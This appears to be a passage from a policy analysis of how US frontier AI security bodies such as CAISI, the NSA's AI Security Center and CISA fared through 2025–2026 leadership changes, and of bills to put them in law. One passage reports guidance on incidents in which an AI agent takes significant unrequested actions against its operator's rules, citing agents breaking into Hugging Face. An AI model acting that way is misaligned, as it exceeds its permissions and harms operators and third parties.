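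The risk is greater in AI because the subject changes quickly. The classified benchmark in Trump's June order covers only hacking. If Congress had written that benchmark into law, officials might need another act to apply the same process to a model that was dangerous in biology, or to give the final decision to an agency other than the NSA.

This is a good argument against writing tests and thresholds into statute, but a weaker one against giving coordination any legal basis. Reagan's order set who leads the naval programme and for how long, without specifying which reactor to build. Congress could similarly write into law Biden's rule that agencies share test results within 30 days, which would still make sense after the models had changed. It could also name an official to receive the results and fund the work, while leaving the tests themselves to technical staff.

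Congress could also require a review every few years without making the body expire if lawmakers miss the date. A sunset clause puts more pressure on them to act, but a useful body could close simply because Congress was too busy to renew it. With a review, Congress can ignore a critical report and leave a poor design in place. A review is probably still the safer choice for incident reporting, where even a short gap could leave a victim without help. A sunset clause suits a temporary study group better, provided that its members have to start work well before the end date.

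## What survived the departures of 2025 and 2026

Enough officials working on frontier AI security left US government posts in 2025 and 2026 to provide a rough test of which arrangements outlast the people who run them. The presidency changed parties, CAISI lost at least three directors (counting one from before it had that name), and the NSA, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence all got new leaders.

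### Who left and when

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump succeeds Biden; Jen Easterly leaves as director of CISA |
| February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, leaves |
| April 2025 | Trump fires the NSA's director, Timothy Haugh, and its deputy director, Wendy Noble |
| June 2025 | The Commerce Secretary turns the institute into CAISI |
| February 2026 | Nick Andersen takes over as CISA's acting director from Madhu Gottumukkala |
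| March | David Sacks steps down as AI czar; the Senate confirms Joshua Rudd to lead the NSA and Cyber Command |
| April | Collin Burns leaves CAISI after four days; Chris Fall replaces him |
| 30 June | Arvind Raman becomes head of NIST |
| 20 July | The Commerce Department confirms Fall's resignation; Raman becomes CAISI's acting director |
| 3 August | Jay Clayton becomes Director of National Intelligence |
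| September | Ronzelle Green replaces Reid Novotny as Cyber Command's head of AI |
| 4 October | Trump gives Clayton the role of AI czar |
| 9 November | Trump nominates Michael LoSapio to lead CISA |

CISA is one of the three leads for classified AI testing. It had gone almost two years without a permanent director by the time Trump nominated LoSapio, a security executive at the software company Palantir, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir's LoSapio to Lead CISA*. The vacancy lasted partly because the White House withdrew an earlier nominee, Sean Plankey, in April. Senator Rick Scott had reportedly blocked him in a dispute over the Department of Homeland Security's cancellation of a Coast Guard contract with a Florida shipyard.

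The reasons for CAISI's changes are less clear. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI before the Commerce Department chose him. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said it had decided on someone else while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Both accounts could be true, since the official did not explain the decision. If the Post is right, finding a director will be harder, because many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies whose models CAISI tests.

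Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to replace him. Khanna instead cited reports that the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. Raman had been in office for 20 days when Fall's resignation became public, so Raman must have started looking for a successor almost immediately. That suggests officials expected Fall to leave, but it doesn't show whether he wanted to. The department said it would name a new director within weeks, but the Associated Press found in November that CAISI still had no permanent director.

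### What each arrangement kept

An arrangement can keep its name or its function and still lose its influence on other agencies. The table scores seven arrangements on name, function and influence, using public evidence up to early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Leaders lost | Name | Function | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS Taskforce | CAISI initiative under Biden's 2024 memorandum | CAISI's directors | Kept, as of May 2026 | Continued, as of May 2026 | Unknown |
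| AI National Security Coordination Group | Biden's 2024 memorandum | The president who created it | Ended | Partly passed to other bodies | Unknown |
| Company testing agreements | Voluntary agreements | CAISI's directors | Kept | Continued, with more companies | Weak in the June restrictions on Anthropic |
| CAISI's public reports | CAISI's general duties; a 2025 White House plan covered some reports on Chinese models | CAISI's directors | Not applicable | Mostly stopped | Reduced |
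| AI Security Center | NSA decision, later a fiscal 2025 law | The NSA's director and deputy director | Changed | Continued | Probably grew |
| Shared leader of the NSA and Cyber Command | Pentagon policy, with protection in law | Haugh | Kept | Continued | Probably kept |
| AI czar | None; the president decides | Sacks | Kept | Passed to Clayton after about six months | Too early to judge |

The TRAINS Taskforce, CAISI's interagency testing group, survived the change of president. NIST reported on 4 May 2026 that the taskforce was still expanding. That report came a month before Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum that the taskforce was helping to carry out, and more than two months before Fall left. CAISI's mission statement still includes joint evaluations with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies but doesn't name the taskforce, so there is little public evidence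 of how the group has fared since May.

The company agreements have held up better because they are with an office and don't lapse when its director leaves. NIST (2026) announced the three newest on 5 May, within about two weeks of Fall's selection, so staff had presumably negotiated most of the terms before he arrived. CAISI also signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to help evaluate AI during purchasing. This could give CAISI another source of influence, because an agency can decline to buy a model that does badly in an evaluation.

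CAISI also kept much of its job when it was renamed in 2025. NIST (2025) described the renamed centre as industry's "primary point of contact" for testing commercial systems, close to the role Biden had given it as the AI Safety Institute. This continuity came even though NIST, its parent institute, had only acting heads of finance, legal affairs, facilities and standards coordination at the time.

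The NSA's AI Security Center had the advantage of being backed by law and part of a large agency. It continued its work under a new name, and Trump added to that work in NSPM-11, his June memorandum.

The centre's October guidance with CAISI and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), defines a new kind of incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's rules. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the AI system is the source of this kind of incident, whereas a computer system is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The new definition fits the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents much better than NSPM-11's definition did. It excludes attacks caused by an outsider's hidden instructions, because the agent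 is then following someone's orders.

CAISI and CISA both had acting directors when they published this guidance, so agencies can evidently do useful joint work without permanent leaders. But writing voluntary advice is fairly easy, because no agency has to give up money or control. Deciding to delay a model the Pentagon wanted would be a harder test.

### Departures, directives and rivals

Fall's resignation did not cause the halt to CAISI's reports, because White House officials ordered the halt in June, while he was still director. NIST (2026) released the assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, three days before the department confirmed his departure, and the joint test of Kimi K3 came out three days after the confirmation. Britain's AI Security Institute also changed directors in August and kept publishing.

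A written instruction didn't protect the reports either. Khanna pointed out that in its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results. That qualifier let officials stop publication without changing the plan.

A struggle between offices is a better explanation. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who would review the most powerful models and how much the public would see. The officials who wanted a larger role for security agencies mostly won. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they also kept their testing framework private. CAISI didn't lead that framework, so the lack of a permanent CAISI director can't explain the secrecy.

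The AI National Security Coordination Group lost its legal basis when Trump rescinded the memorandum that created it. He gave some of its work to other bodies, such as the Committee on National Security Systems. The group may have stopped meeting long before June 2026, or never met much at all, because Biden left office only weeks after its deadline to form. If so, the new directive formally ended a group that had already stopped working when the presidency changed.

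The effect of Sacks's exit is harder to assess. By late April, about a month after he stepped down, the National Cyber Director's office was meeting companies about Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. His absence may have made it easier for security officials to take the lead. But Mythos would probably have alarmed them whoever was czar, and Sacks, though outside the government, reportedly still had enough influence in May to help delay Trump's order.

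When Clayton became Director of National Intelligence, he automatically became responsible for the tasks NSPM-11 assigns to the director, several of which were due two months later.

The reason CAISI has kept a low profile since the summer is also unclear. Its acting director has another demanding job, it has lost staff, its budget is small, and White House officials have asked its staff to report to them informally. Any of these could slow its work. A permanent director might argue harder for publishing reports, but Fall was in the job when the halt began and didn't prevent it.

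At CISA, too, the effects of staff losses are hard to separate from those of lacking a confirmed director. In September, House Democrats introduced a bill to assess the agency's staffing needs, according to MeriTalk. They said the administration had dismissed, sidelined or driven out almost 1,000 staff. If CISA contributes little to classified testing, the loss of specialists could explain it at least as well as the lack of a confirmed director. A new director could reverse some of the acting head's decisions within weeks but would need much longer to rebuild a team.

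These changes all happened in less than two years, with only one change of party in the White House. TRAINS was two months old when Trump took office, and some of the arrangements he created in 2026 have not yet been through a change of president. Earlier research found that organisations were most at risk at about five to ten years old, so survival until now is only weak evidence that these bodies will last. The record also shows closures and published work more clearly than influence.

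### Writing CAISI into law

Congress could make CAISI harder to close by giving it its own statute. On 25 June, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

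The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI gets now. An authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in separate laws. Obernolte called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because he couldn't yet say how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but didn't want the issue to endanger the bill.

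Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. If each expert cost $400,000 a year, $20 million would pay for 50 and $100 million for 250. The cap could keep CAISI from spending a larger budget on the people it most needs.

The best argument for the bill is that the ability to test models takes years to build. Specialists are more likely to leave companies for CAISI, and other agencies have more reason to lend it staff, if a new Commerce Secretary can't abolish the office. CAISI's work has some support in both parties. In a June statement, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd's office backed its public research as a way to strengthen American AI, while Khanna, a Democrat, has pressed the administration to give it a permanent director.

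One argument against a statute is that it could preserve a poor division of work. Some officials already think CAISI and the new classified testing group duplicate each other, and a law that assigned specific tests to CAISI would make it harder to merge the two.

Disagreement over state AI laws could be a bigger obstacle. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are also drafting a broader bill that would establish CAISI in statute, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Supporters of those state laws might oppose the bill even if they want a stronger CAISI. A separate CAISI bill would avoid that dispute, but it would appeal less to members who mainly want to override state laws.

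A statute also might not have prevented the problems of 2026. The White House could still have removed Burns, and officials could have halted the reports, unless Congress had prohibited it. Requiring publication of an unclassified summary of each completed evaluation within, say, 90 days would protect the reports more directly than a permanent name would. Congress could let officials delay a summary that would expose an unrepaired flaw, as long as they told the relevant committees.

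In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to require developers of advanced AI to take part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. Its testers would have the legal power over companies that CAISI lacks, as well as the expertise of the weapons laboratories. But the programme would add a third tester to CAISI and the NSA, so Congress would need to decide how the three share models and results.

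The AI Security Center already has the kind of legal footing that CAISI's supporters want. It has gained influence while CAISI has lost some, but its legal footing may have contributed little to that. The centre belongs to a powerful intelligence agency at a time when the White House sees advanced AI mainly as a security problem.

### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

The annual defence bill is another possible route, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The House approved its version for fiscal 2027 on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That version includes a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents and flaws across the Defense Department, which would give part of the Pentagon's incident work a basis in law. But the programme would mainly cover the department's own systems,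 and CISA and CAISI would still depend on the Pentagon to share what it learned.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different version on 12 June. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, it would create an under secretary for cyber, information and networks, who would also serve as the Pentagon's chief information officer and principal cyber adviser. Several Pentagon officials now share supervision of the NSA and Cyber Command, and the new post could simplify it. However, another official would then hold several jobs, with the same risk that a vacancy affects all of them.

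Neither provision would write CAISI or its interagency testing into law, but the bills suggest ways to make officials do what Congress wants. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate version restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Trump's NSPM-11 has no such penalty for missing a deadline. Field also sees both versions as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power, after a year in which some lawmakers objected to firings of military leaders that they considered politically motivated.

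Disputes largely unrelated to AI have held up the bill. On 14 July, senators voted 50–46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, after Democrats objected to Trump's military actions involving Iran and to the bill's overall cost. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's version. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Congress often finishes the defence bill in December, but CAISI's supporters may have to start again in the new Congress.
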